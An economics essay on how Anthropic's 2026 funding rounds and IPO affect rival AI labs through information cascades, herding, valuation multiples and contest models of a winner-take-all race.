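Most funding announcements contain both good and bad news for rival labs. *Anthropic raises $30 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the press release for the February 2026 round, in which Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion and more than 500 customers each spending at least $1 million a year. These figures are encouraging for OpenAI and Google too, because they show how much companies will pay for AI. Anthropic also called itself the market leader in enterprise AI and coding, which is bad news for both rivals.

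Nvidia's investment in SSI is evidence more about SSI than about other labs. Nvidia described SSI's work as a new research direction, so investors can learn little from its approval about the methods other labs use. If the new direction turned out to be much better, it could even make some of those labs' work obsolete.

In ordinary industries, the shared part usually seems to be larger. Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues (2019), in *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment*, studied US firms and their competitors with similar products from 1996 to 2011. A firm can take sales from its competitors, but changes in total demand move all their sales in the same direction. Changes in demand had the stronger effect for most firms, and for fewer than 10%, sales tended to fall when their competitors' sales rose. Frontier AI could be an exception if a single lab ends up with most of the market.

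### Information cascades

Oreskovic counted two lead investors, five co-leads and 36 other participants in the February round. Two papers from 1992 explain why those 43 investments could reflect closer to two independent judgments than 43.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describe people who decide one after another. An informational cascade begins when the next person's best choice is to copy the earlier decisions, whatever that person privately knows. In a version of their model for investors, an investment costs 0.5 and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each investor does private research that gives the right answer 75% of the time. Everyone can see the earlier decisions but not the research behind them.

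1. The first investor has nothing else to go on, so she follows her own research. Suppose it is favourable and she invests.
2. The second investor can tell from this that her research was favourable. If his is too, he invests. If his is unfavourable, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. The third investor sees two people investing. Even if her own research is unfavourable, she should put the chance of success at about 58%, because the first finding was certainly favourable and the second probably was. She invests either way.
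4. The fourth investor learns nothing from the third one's decision, because she would have invested whatever her research showed. He is in the same position as she was, so he invests as well, and so does everyone after him.

If the first two investors make opposite choices, the third is in the same position as the first. But after ten investors, the chance that no cascade has started is about 0.02%.

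When each investor's research is right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades end in the right decision. An outsider who sees 43 investments in a row can therefore be only 81% confident that investing was right, which is only slightly more than the 75% that one investor's research would justify. If all 43 investors had pooled their research and followed the majority, they would have been right well over 99% of the time.

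Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and general opinion favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so he goes by general opinion and picks A. Everyone else does the same, and all 100 eat at the worse restaurant. If the second person had followed his own information, the rest would have chosen B.

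The two models have different implications for rival labs. In the first, people decide whether to do something at all. If the decision is whether to invest in frontier AI, a cascade can bring money to every lab. In Banerjee's model, people choose between options, such as two restaurants, and a crowd at one leaves the other empty. A cascade into Anthropic could instead draw money away from OpenAI.

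Private funding also differs from both models. Outsiders see which investors said yes but rarely hear who said no, so the list will look more impressive than it should to anyone who forgets about the refusals. In the first model the cost never changes, whereas share prices normally rise as buyers arrive, which makes copying them less attractive. Romano, in *Informational cascades in financial economics*, notes that one might expect this to stop herding, but that theorists have found ways for cascades to arise in financial markets anyway. Investors within a private round generally all pay the same price, so the first model fits fairly well there, but it fits less well between rounds. Anthropic's valuation went from $380 billion to $965 billion in about three months, so an investor who wanted to copy the February group in May had to be much more optimistic than that group had been.

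Cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public fact less informative than one person's private research can be enough to break a cascade, however many people have joined. Public information also makes people more likely to end up in the right cascade. With 1,000 people, an average of one public release raises that chance from 81% to 86%, and ten releases raise it to 98%. As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish results every quarter. If a cascade has been inflating its valuation or those of its rivals, regular results should correct the mistake sooner and make the reversal more abrupt.

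If the best-informed investor decides first, everyone else copies that decision and a cascade starts immediately. Nvidia could easily be that investor for SSI, since few others would trust their own judgement of the research over Nvidia's.

### Herding to protect a reputation

People in a cascade are trying to make money, but professional investors also have to think about how they look to their clients and employers. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers may copy each other and ignore what they know because they want to seem competent. A fund manager looks worse for wrongly staying out of AI than for losing money on it alongside everyone else, because a shared loss looks like bad luck.

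In the original model, managers herd partly because good managers tend to reach the same conclusions, since they all see the truth. A manager who agrees with the others looks more like a good one. Scharfstein and Stein thought herding depended on this, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, show that in nearly all cases it doesn't. Managers in the model herd even when good ones are no more likely to agree with each other, so herding could be more common than the original paper suggested.

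Reputational herding happens only when investors have someone to impress. Banerjee points out that the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model are rewarded for convincing somebody else that they are right, while the people in his own model keep all the gains from their choices. Reputational herding therefore seems more likely to affect venture firms and pension plans than Jaan Tallinn, who could invest his own money in Anthropic in 2021 without explaining himself to clients. Anthropic's later investors mostly manage other people's money, so this kind of herding has probably become a bigger risk as the rounds have grown.

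Missing one lab's round can also lead investors fairly directly to its rivals. A manager who missed the chance to invest in Anthropic, and whose clients keep asking about AI, can buy shares in OpenAI instead. This would happen even if Anthropic's round gave investors no new information about OpenAI.

The two kinds of herding should end differently. Investors in a cascade think the investment is more likely than not to succeed, and mildly bad news can change their minds. Reputational herders may already have private doubts, and they may keep investing after bad news confirms them as long as their peers do, so the herd can survive several disappointments. But once a few respected managers leave, the others can safely follow, and many may do so at once.

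Anthropic's public offering is a weak test of whether investors were in a cascade. Its S-1 contained some discouraging facts, including slower growth and enormous computing commitments. These might have broken a very fragile cascade, but investors still paid more than Anthropic's proposed price range. The S-1 also contained plenty of good news, though, so investors may simply have weighed all the information and liked the company.

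### What studies of investors and firms have found

Venture investors respond to public share prices. *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* (Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2008) studied US venture investing from 1975 to 1998 and found that when stock market signals became more favourable to an industry, the venture firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investments the most. The extra investments did not do significantly worse than usual. If excitement alone had driven them, one would expect inexperienced firms to react most and the new investments to do badly.

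*Do Venture Capital Investors Learn from Public Markets?* finds that when share prices contain more information, venture firms are less likely to invest in stages or share a deal with other firms, both of which limit a risk they don't fully understand. The effect seems to be causal, and investors seem to learn mainly about a startup's chances of going public. By that logic, Anthropic's successful listing could make investors more confident that they can eventually sell their shares in other labs.

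Investors also learn from regulatory filings. *Public Market Information and Venture Capital Investment* (Gibbons, 2022) traced visits to the US regulator's online archive to individual venture firms. Before most deals, the firms had looked at filings from public companies in the startup's industry. Those that looked at more filings were more likely to later sell the startup to another company, and the link was stronger for venture firms with weaker reputations, which have less access to private information. Anthropic's S-1 is the kind of filing they would look for, and any investor considering a rival can now use it to study Anthropic's margins and customers for free.

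Companies also learn from each other's share prices. In *Learning from peers' stock prices and corporate investment*, Foucault and Frésard (2014) found that a firm invests 5.9% more when its peers' valuation is one standard deviation higher. The link is stronger for firms whose managers seem less well informed, and it weakens significantly after a firm goes public and has its own share price. This suggests that an unlisted lab such as SSI might pay particular attention to how investors value Anthropic.

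Good news about an industry can raise prices and investment at the same time, even if no one is learning from anyone else. To rule this out, Dessaint and colleagues studied price changes unrelated to a firm's prospects. When many people withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares, and the prices of those shares fall for a while. The researchers estimated how much each fund would have sold if it had cut all its holdings in proportion, which removes the effect of the fund's choices about which companies to sell. They then looked at what those companies' competitors did.

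A one-standard-deviation fall in this meaningless part of peers' prices led the average competitor to cut its investment in fixed capital by 4.3% relative to the average level, or about $29 billion a year across all the firms. Managers evidently couldn't tell that the falls meant nothing. If they are equally bad at spotting prices that are too high, an inflated valuation for one lab could lead others to spend too much. The study looked only at falls, so this is a guess.

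Dessaint and colleagues found that the meaningless price changes had no significant effect on how easily or cheaply competitors could raise money, which counts against the critics' claim that a lab's success makes investors keener to fund its rivals. Instead, the managers' view of their own opportunities changed. The result may not apply to OpenAI or SSI, because the study covered listed companies, and a frontier lab that spends more than it earns depends far more on outside investors. It is more relevant to Google, which can pay for much of its AI work from its own profits and could respond to Anthropic's valuation by spending more without raising any money.

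## How one lab's valuation sets prices for others

An investor in one of Anthropic's rivals can price the company by estimating the cash it will eventually produce and what that cash is worth today. For a frontier lab, the result depends heavily on guesses. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data firm PitchBook, estimated Anthropic's fair value at between $180 billion and $1.65 trillion, depending on its profit margins and its revenue in 2030.

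Analysts can price a company more quickly by starting from the price of a similar one, called a comparable. As the finance professor Damodaran argued in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026), investors would price Anthropic and OpenAI at their IPOs using measures such as run-rate revenue, rather than estimate their intrinsic value.

### From one company's multiple to another's price

Valuation by comparables has four steps:

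1. Choose a peer, such as another lab that sells similar models to similar customers.
2. Divide the peer's valuation by its revenue to get its multiple. For Anthropic in May 2026, this was 965 ÷ 47 ≈ 20.5.
3. Adjust the multiple for differences. A company that is smaller, riskier or growing more slowly than its peer gets a discount.
4. Multiply the result by the revenue of the company for sale.

A hypothetical rival with $2 billion of run-rate revenue would be worth $41 billion at Anthropic's full multiple of 20.5 times run-rate revenue, or $20.5 billion with a 50% discount. Nobody can calculate the right discount, and an investor keen to get into the deal might settle for 20%, which gives about $33 billion.

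The method carries over Anthropic's multiple, so a higher valuation for Anthropic doesn't automatically mean a higher price for the rival.

| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple | Implied price of a rival with $2 billion of revenue, before any discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | About $5 billion | 37 | $73 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | $54 billion |
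| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 | $41 billion |
| November 2026 (offer price) | About $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 | $45 billion |

*The November revenue figure is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.*

Anthropic's valuation rose sharply between September 2025 and May 2026, but the valuation its revenue multiple implied for a rival with a constant $2 billion of revenue fell by over 40%. Anthropic's rounds could still have helped such a rival if, without them, investors would have expected multiples to fall further. But the trillion-dollar headlines alone are poor evidence that the rounds helped.

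Anthropic's own backers also valued it by comparison with other companies. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that six of them expected a listing at $2 trillion or more, about 43 times Anthropic's last disclosed revenue. Anthropic had no listed American peer, but the software company Palantir and the cloud company Nebius had traded at about 55 times revenue. One investor called 30 times "the incredibly low end". The venture investor Tunguz used Nvidia's multiple of 22 times revenue to estimate when Anthropic might become the world's most valuable company. This method is somewhat circular, because if Palantir is overpriced, investors can carry the mistake over to Anthropic and then to its rivals without anyone checking whether the original price made sense.

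### Fewer shares for the same money

Suppose the hypothetical rival needs $1 billion. It would have to sell 4.9% of the company at a post-money valuation of $20.5 billion, but only 2.4% at $41 billion. After four rounds on the same terms, the original owners would have 82% of the company at the lower valuation and 91% at the higher one. At the higher valuation, a lab that pays its researchers partly in shares also gives each hire fewer shares.

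A higher valuation matters less to a very large lab. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a deal in which OpenAI would have sold about 0.9% of itself. At its March valuation of $852 billion, it would have had to sell about 1.3% to raise the same amount. The difference is worth several billion dollars to OpenAI's owners, but it probably wouldn't decide whether OpenAI could afford its next model.

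### Labs with no revenue

Investors cannot use a revenue multiple to value a lab that sells nothing. Rolfes's comparison of AI companies lists SSI, valued at $32 billion, with a multiple of "infinity". Investors in such a lab have to compare its founders, staff and stated goals with those of other labs, and then look at what those labs are worth.

Like SSI, Thinking Machines Lab was founded by a former senior OpenAI employee, Mira Murati, who had been chief technology officer. The lab raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, before it had released a product. Anthropic is the obvious success story for investors in both labs, since former OpenAI staff founded it too.

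For these labs, Anthropic's headline valuation matters more than its multiple, because it suggests how much a successful lab can be worth. But the link between its valuation and theirs looks weak. In March 2025, investors reportedly valued SSI at around half of Anthropic's $61.5 billion, although Anthropic had revenue and SSI had none. If SSI had kept pace with Anthropic, it would have been worth about $500 billion by May 2026, but Rolfes was still using $32 billion in June 2026. A private company's price usually stays the same until it sells more shares, so the $32 billion figure doesn't show what investors would have paid by then.

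Analysts have tried to value labs using broader scores instead of revenue. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) introduced a framework that Rolfes used to rate five companies on efficiency, revenue, computing supply, governance and lasting advantages. Anthropic scored 8.2 out of 10 and SSI 2.3. Their valuations came to $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $13.9 billion for SSI. At Anthropic's price per point, SSI would be worth about $271 billion, which is hard to believe for a company Rolfes puts in the "distressed" tier. Such scores may help rank labs, but they can't replace a revenue multiple.

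### What a headline valuation leaves out

The extra rights that come with preferred shares can greatly inflate a headline valuation. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used legal filings to estimate the fair value of 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations were 48% too high on average, and 14 were more than double the fair value. About 15% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a return in a public offering, and 30% had promised to repay them ahead of all other shareholders.

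An earlier version, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), explains how this happened at the payments company Square. In 2014 Square sold shares at $15.46. It had 388 million shares of all kinds, so the press reported a valuation of $6 billion. But Square had promised that the new investors would get at least $18.56 a share if it went public, and would get their money back before anyone else if another company bought it. Gornall and Strebulaev accounted for these promises and estimated that Square was worth $2.2 billion. It went public a year later at $9 a share and had to give those investors extra shares to make up the difference.

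A company can report a higher valuation while its value is falling. SpaceX did so in 2008, after several failed launches, by promising new investors twice their money back. Its reported valuation rose 36%, but the researchers estimate that its fair value fell 67%.

If Anthropic's $965 billion valuation was overstated by the average 48%, its fair value was about $652 billion and its multiple about 14. The hypothetical rival would then be worth $28 billion instead of $41 billion. The average is probably too high for Anthropic, though, because such protections are worth most when a company may fail or list at a low price, and Anthropic listed six months later for over 50% more. A rival selling preferred shares with similar rights can also reasonably compare its headline price with Anthropic's, but the comparison is misleading when one lab has had to promise investors much more than the other.

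Some investors pay partly in computing credits, which a lab can spend only in the investor's data centers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion, half in cash and half in credits that cost it 50 cents per dollar to supply. The lab announces a $10 billion investment, but it costs the cloud company only $7.5 billion. Suppliers who pay in cash can also afford a high price, for the same reason Nvidia could with SSI. Anthropic's Series H investors included the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. An investor with nothing to sell to the lab has less reason to match the price they paid.

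Investors may also commit money in instalments, or tranches, that depend on later events, as Nvidia planned to do with OpenAI. An investor who can stop paying if things go badly takes less risk than one who pays everything at once, so may accept a higher price per share.

Run-rate revenue worked well for software companies when fewer than 5% of customers left each year, but The Economist's *Tech giants, investor spending on AI verging on unhinged* warns that it is becoming less reliable for AI startups. Rolfes expected Anthropic's accounts to show revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion for all of 2026, which would make its May valuation 22 to 28 times that revenue. He thought revenue might be closer to $25 billion to $35 billion, for a multiple of 28 to 39, without the cloud companies' cut and sales to Amazon and Google, which are Anthropic investors.

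Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer spends $100 on a lab's models through a cloud marketplace that keeps $20, Anthropic would count $100 of revenue and OpenAI would count $80. Suppose customers spend $2 billion on a rival's models this way. At Anthropic's ratio of valuation to revenue, the same business would be worth $41 billion under Anthropic's accounting and $33 billion under OpenAI's.

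When revenue grows this fast, a valuation multiple also depends on which month's revenue is used. Tunguz warns in *How does the market value an AI harness?* that the AI startup Decagon's multiple of 129 is probably too high, because it divides a January 2026 valuation by an October 2025 revenue estimate. Anthropic's February valuation was 27 times its February revenue but 13 times its April revenue.

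Even an accurate multiple may be a poor basis for valuing a lab. Albergotti (2026), in *Is revenue the wrong way to value AI?*, argues that revenue and profit are poor predictors of who will win in the long run. An investor who agrees might pay far more than Anthropic's multiple for a lab with little revenue but promising research.

### A price that changes every day

A private lab's price can be months out of date, but since November investors have been able to check Anthropic's share price every trading day. If it falls sharply while a rival is negotiating a round, the rival's investors can ask for a lower price the same day.

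A lab's valuation can still be ambiguous after it lists. Singh points out in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that Anthropic's prospectus could support either valuation. Dividing those figures by annualized third-quarter revenue gives multiples of 15 and 19, compared with 22 at the offer price if one counts about 18 billion shares. Using Anthropic as a comparable for a rival therefore requires counting both companies' shares in the same way.

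Investors can also now compare margins. Rolfes predicted that Anthropic's gross margin would become the benchmark for OpenAI's offering, and that OpenAI would have to explain why a business more dependent on consumers deserved a similar multiple. But he saw a risk for Anthropic too. If it reported a 44% margin and OpenAI then reported 25%, investors might decide that Anthropic was better, or they might conclude that the normal margin for a frontier lab was somewhere in between and that Anthropic's wouldn't last. In the second case, OpenAI's accounts would lower Anthropic's price.

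### Rivals priced against Anthropic

Rolfes's note is one of the clearest examples of an analyst pricing frontier labs side by side. These are his figures from June 2026:

| Company | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Databricks (data software) | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | 24.8 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
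| xAI (part of SpaceX) | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78.1 |
| SSI | $32 billion | None | – |

Of the four companies with revenue, Anthropic had the most revenue and the lowest multiple, so the smaller companies show no sign of the discount for size that the textbook method calls for. The xAI figure comes from its merger with SpaceX, so it is weaker evidence of what outside investors would pay. But an investor who applied Anthropic's multiple to OpenAI would have offered at most about $680 billion, well below OpenAI's March valuation.

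OpenAI seems to have seen comparison with Anthropic as a threat. In October it was trying to raise about $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. A source told Reuters that OpenAI wanted to finish before Anthropic's filings invited comparisons, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*. Edward Best, a capital markets lawyer who was not involved, said OpenAI might want to set its valuation without a peer benchmark. The source is anonymous, but OpenAI would have had a reason to wait for Anthropic's filings if it had expected them to raise its own valuation.

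By early November, OpenAI had accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.4 trillion it first sought (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). On the $50 billion of annualized revenue it was reporting to investors, that was a cut from 28 times revenue to 25. Anthropic reportedly wanted $2 trillion, or 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, but its offer price was about 22 times. The two labs' multiples fell together, as one would expect either if investors were comparing the labs or if they had simply become less keen on AI.

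The comparison with Anthropic could be much more damaging for China's listed labs. Xu, in *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions*, compared Zhipu's valuation of about $9 billion with Anthropic's $350 billion in January 2026 and called Zhipu's tiny. According to Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026), Zhipu's market value had passed $112 billion by late May, on 2025 revenue of 724 million yuan, or roughly $100 million. That is more than 1,000 times revenue. At Anthropic's May multiple, Zhipu would have been worth about $2 billion. Zhipu's revenue had probably grown since 2025, but even a tenfold increase would have left its multiple above 100, so its investors were clearly not applying Anthropic's multiple.

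Investors in other AI labs may now find Anthropic's valuation harder to ignore. 吕 (2026) writes in *Anthropic首秀“高开低走”，港美AI股承压，OpenAI面临新定价* that Anthropic's listing gives investors in Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax a new reference point for comparing growth, customers and computing costs. 吕 also expects Anthropic's public price to matter in OpenAI's future funding talks, although OpenAI agreed to its lower valuation before Anthropic listed. Pritchard (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* that on December 2, OpenAI still had only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it was then seeking. Anyone considering investing in the rest of the round could check Anthropic's share price first.

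## How winner-take-all forecasts change what rivals spend

A higher share price lets a rival lab raise money more cheaply, but how much it wants to raise depends on what it hopes to win. A winner-take-all forecast predicts that one or a few labs will gain a lead that others cannot close. Such a forecast gives rivals a reason to spend more, because the prize would be enormous, but also a reason to spend less or give up, because nobody could catch the leader.

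### A contest between equals

Economists often study this kind of competition with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. *The theory of contests*, by Corchón, sets out the model and later extensions. In the model, several contestants compete for one prize by spending money they won't get back. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, so a lab that spends $20 billion when all the labs together spend $100 billion has a 20% chance.

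If the prize is worth V, one lab spends G and all the labs together spend T, that lab's expected profit is:

(G ÷ T) × V − G

The lab should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. That happens when V × (T − G) ÷ T² = 1. With n equal labs, T is n times G, which gives:

- spending per lab: (n − 1)V ÷ n²
- total spending: (n − 1)V ÷ n

With four equal labs and a prize of $1 trillion, each lab spends $187.5 billion, for a total of $750 billion. A one-in-four chance at the prize is worth $250 billion, so each lab's expected profit is $62.5 billion. No lab can increase that profit by changing its spending while the others keep theirs the same. Raising its spending to $250 billion would reduce its expected profit to $57.7 billion, and cutting it to $125 billion would reduce the profit to $56.8 billion.

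Doubling the prize doubles each lab's spending, to $375 billion. The labs base their spending on the prize they expect, so a forecast they believe has the same effect whether it is true or false.

A bigger prize also attracts more contestants. Suppose anyone who could start a lab could make $62.5 billion doing something else. New labs then enter until each lab's expected profit, V ÷ n², falls to that level, where V is the prize and n is the number of labs. If the prize quadruples from $1 trillion to $4 trillion, the number of labs doubles from four to eight, and total spending rises about 4.7 times, from $750 billion to $3.5 trillion.

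The formula can also be used to infer the value of the prize from what labs spend. If four equal labs each staked $800 billion, Mowshowitz's rough figure for Anthropic's computing commitments, they would be acting as if the prize were worth about $4.3 trillion. This overstates what Anthropic believes the prize is worth, because much of that computing power will serve paying customers and earn its cost back whoever wins.

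### When one lab's money goes further

A lab with better researchers, models or data may get more out of each dollar. Suppose there are two labs and the leader's money is *a* times as effective as its rival's. The same calculation shows that both labs spend:

aV ÷ (1 + a)²

| Leader's advantage (a) | Spending by each lab | With a $1 trillion prize | Rival's chance of winning | Rival's expected profit |
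|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 0.25V | $250 billion | 50% | $250 billion |
| 3 | 0.1875V | $187.5 billion | 25% | $62.5 billion |
| 9 | 0.09V | $90 billion | 10% | $10 billion |

When two labs compete for a winner-take-all prize, the one behind spends less as the leader's advantage grows, because each extra dollar improves its chances less. The leader cuts back by the same amount, since it can stay ahead while spending less. So if a safety-focused lab could convince its only rival that the lab was too far ahead to catch, without making the prize look bigger, both would spend less.

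### When the bigger prize outweighs the lead

Take a rival that thinks it is level with the leader and so spends a quarter of V. It then hears a forecast and concludes that the prize is *m* times as large as it had thought, and that the leader's money is *a* times as effective as its own. It will spend more than before if:

m > (1 + a)² ÷ 4a

For the forecast to raise a rival's spending, the prize has to look at least a third larger if the leader's advantage is 3, 2.8 times as large if it is 9, and 5.5 times as large if it is 20. If, because of the forecast, a rival values the prize at $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the rival raises its spending from $250 billion to $375 billion when it puts the leader's advantage at 3, but cuts it to $180 billion when it puts the advantage at 9.

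Rivals are more likely to believe a lab's estimate of the market's size than its claim that they can't catch up. Any lab would like its competitors to give up, so they should be suspicious of the second claim, and they can check it against their own unreleased models. They have less reason to doubt the market estimate. OpenAI's managers could repeat Anthropic's $40 trillion estimate to their own investors, but would be unlikely to repeat a claim that OpenAI had already lost.

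In its 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic predicted that an uncatchable lead would emerge several years later. Anthropic itself was behind OpenAI at the time. A rival that believed the forecast would have seen a huge prize and a contest that was still open, the combination that leads to the most spending in the model.

The discouragement is much sharper for a weak lab facing several strong ones. Corchón's condition for staying in a contest implies that a lab facing two equally strong leaders should spend nothing once their money is twice as effective as its own. With three such leaders, the threshold falls to 1.5 times. The leaders then compete with each other as equals. So a forecast that a few labs will win should discourage newcomers while giving the labs at the front, such as OpenAI and Google, a reason to spend more.

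### What the model leaves out

In Tullock's model, the winner gets everything, while a real runner-up might keep a good business. If four labs were certain to split $600 billion of the $1 trillion evenly, they would be competing only for the other $400 billion, and each would spend $75 billion instead of $187.5 billion. The formula also gives the amount a lab would like to spend, but the lab's investors have to agree, and they may have a different view of the prize or the lab's chances.

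Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable, knowing that faster progress raises the risk of a catastrophe for all of them. In the baseline case, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, and each lab puts 50% of its compute into this research. That share falls to 8% if a head start matters half as much, and rises to 95%, the most the model allows, if it matters twice as much. Gan chose the strength of the contest to produce the 50%, so that number isn't evidence about real labs. But the changes suggest that labs may respond strongly if they believe small leads will be decisive, even if the prize stays the same size.

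Shared danger can also weaken the discouragement effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms for which advancing carries a risk of disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. A firm that is far behind has less profit to lose. Suppose firms split a market in proportion to how advanced their technology is. If a firm is level with its rival and improves its technology by 10%, its share rises from 50% to 52.4%, which increases its profits by about 5%. If the rival is nine times as advanced, the same improvement raises the firm's share from 10% to 10.9%, an increase of about 9%. So a firm that is behind may accept more danger for the same improvement. This applies best to a lab that has already raised its money, because research costs nothing in the model.

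*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when there are enough firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though their average payoff from reaching it is negative. It also finds that giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier. If so, money that reaches rivals speeds up the race.

Labs may also misjudge their own chances. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) examines contestants who overestimate how effective their spending is. With four equal labs, spending rises with overconfidence until each lab thinks its money is three times as effective as it is. At that point each lab spends $250 billion on the $1 trillion prize, so their combined spending equals the prize. Beyond that point spending falls, because each lab thinks it is winning easily. People in contest experiments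 often spend more than the theory predicts, according to surveys cited in *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*, so the basic formula may underestimate spending even when no lab is overconfident.

### Pre-emption and leapfrogging

In Tullock's model, all rivals choose their spending once, at the same time. Real labs can watch each other and change their plans. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a lead can matter much more when rivals can respond to each other.

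In the simplest example, two firms work on the same invention, and there is enough profit for one firm but not for two. The longer a firm has been working, the more likely it is to succeed at any moment. The firm that started first always has more experience, so if both kept going, it would be the first to have enough to make continuing worthwhile even against a competitor. The follower would then have to quit, having lost everything it had spent. The follower can foresee this, so it quits at the start, even if it began only a day later and had almost the same chance of making the discovery.

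The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. In a second example, the firms need a preliminary breakthrough before they can finish the invention, and the follower might make it first. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard, and a firm drops out only if it falls too far behind. Secrecy has a similar effect, because a follower can catch up before the leader notices and responds. The faster firms can see what their rivals are doing, the closer the outcome is to that of the first example.

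Frontier AI looks more like the second example, since each new generation of models gives followers another chance. SSI's fundraising only really makes sense as a bet that secret research will let it leapfrog rivals despite having far less money than Anthropic. Anthropic's S-1 may have made its progress easier to track. In this theory, that would discourage followers if Anthropic's lead looked secure, but the filing mostly made it look fragile.

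In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader in a race makes more effort than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap between them narrows. Experiments support only part of this. In Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), people invested in simulated research races, and their average effort was highest when they were tied. But in an earlier test of Harris and Vickers' theory, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a monopoly.

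The experiments give some reason to think that followers are harder to discourage than the theory implies, and that close races produce heavy spending. However, the players were not AI companies, and the stakes were small.

The threat of pre-emption also changes when labs spend. With a risky new technology, it is usually better to learn more before investing, but waiting is less attractive if a rival may win in the meantime. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) uses a model of this kind to explain why the United States and China are accelerating AI development even though, under standard investment theory, such great uncertainty should make them delay. A lab that believes it will be too late to compete after a certain date has the same reason to hurry.

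### Investors' fear of falling behind their peers

Investors may fund a race even if they expect to lose money on it. In *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007) show that rational, cautious investors can overinvest in a risky technology, sometimes until its expected return is negative. They do this because some of what they want to buy is scarce, and its price depends on how rich everyone else is. Rigoglioso (2007), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of housing.

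Suppose AI shares have a one-in-eight chance of paying $7 for every dollar invested and otherwise pay nothing. On average, they lose 12.5 cents per dollar. Everyone in a town has $100, and all but one person puts $10 into these shares.

- If AI succeeds, the others have $160 each and house prices rise in step. The investor who stayed out still has $100 and can afford 37.5% less housing than her neighbours.
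- If it fails, the others have $90 each and house prices fall. She can afford 11% more than they can.

An investor who stays out ends up about 5% ahead of her neighbours on average, but has a one-in-eight chance of falling far behind them. If she is cautious enough, she will give up that average lead to avoid the risk, and buy shares she expects to lose money on.

This differs from herding to protect a reputation because the investor has nobody to impress. It could affect people investing their own savings as well as fund managers, and the public has been able to buy Anthropic shares since November. DeMarzo and colleagues find that investors overinvest more when the technology is riskier. A winner-take-all forecast makes AI look riskier, with a few enormous winners and many total losses, so it should strengthen this fear.

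It is less clear that the fear would send money to rivals. An investor who expects only one winner, probably Anthropic, gets no protection from OpenAI shares, since they would be worthless if Anthropic won, which is the case she is worried about. OpenAI shares help her only if she is unsure who will win or expects several labs to succeed, in which case she may want to own some of each.

Companies can overspend along with their investors. Rigoglioso describes how telecommunications firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed in the late 1990s. By 2003 the networks had lost more than 90% of their value, and telecommunications companies made up 60% of US corporate bankruptcies, measured by net worth. Investors in rival AI labs could also lose nearly everything, but their money would still have sped up the race, just as the telecommunications spending still got the cable laid.

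### Whether frontier AI is winner-take-all

Much of the case for concentration rests on cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described the market as highly concentrated because developing a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The labs now commit hundreds of billions to computing power. These costs keep newcomers out, but they don't give any one leader an advantage over the others as long as investors will fund several of them. When Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* warned that the company's lead could be fleeting, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

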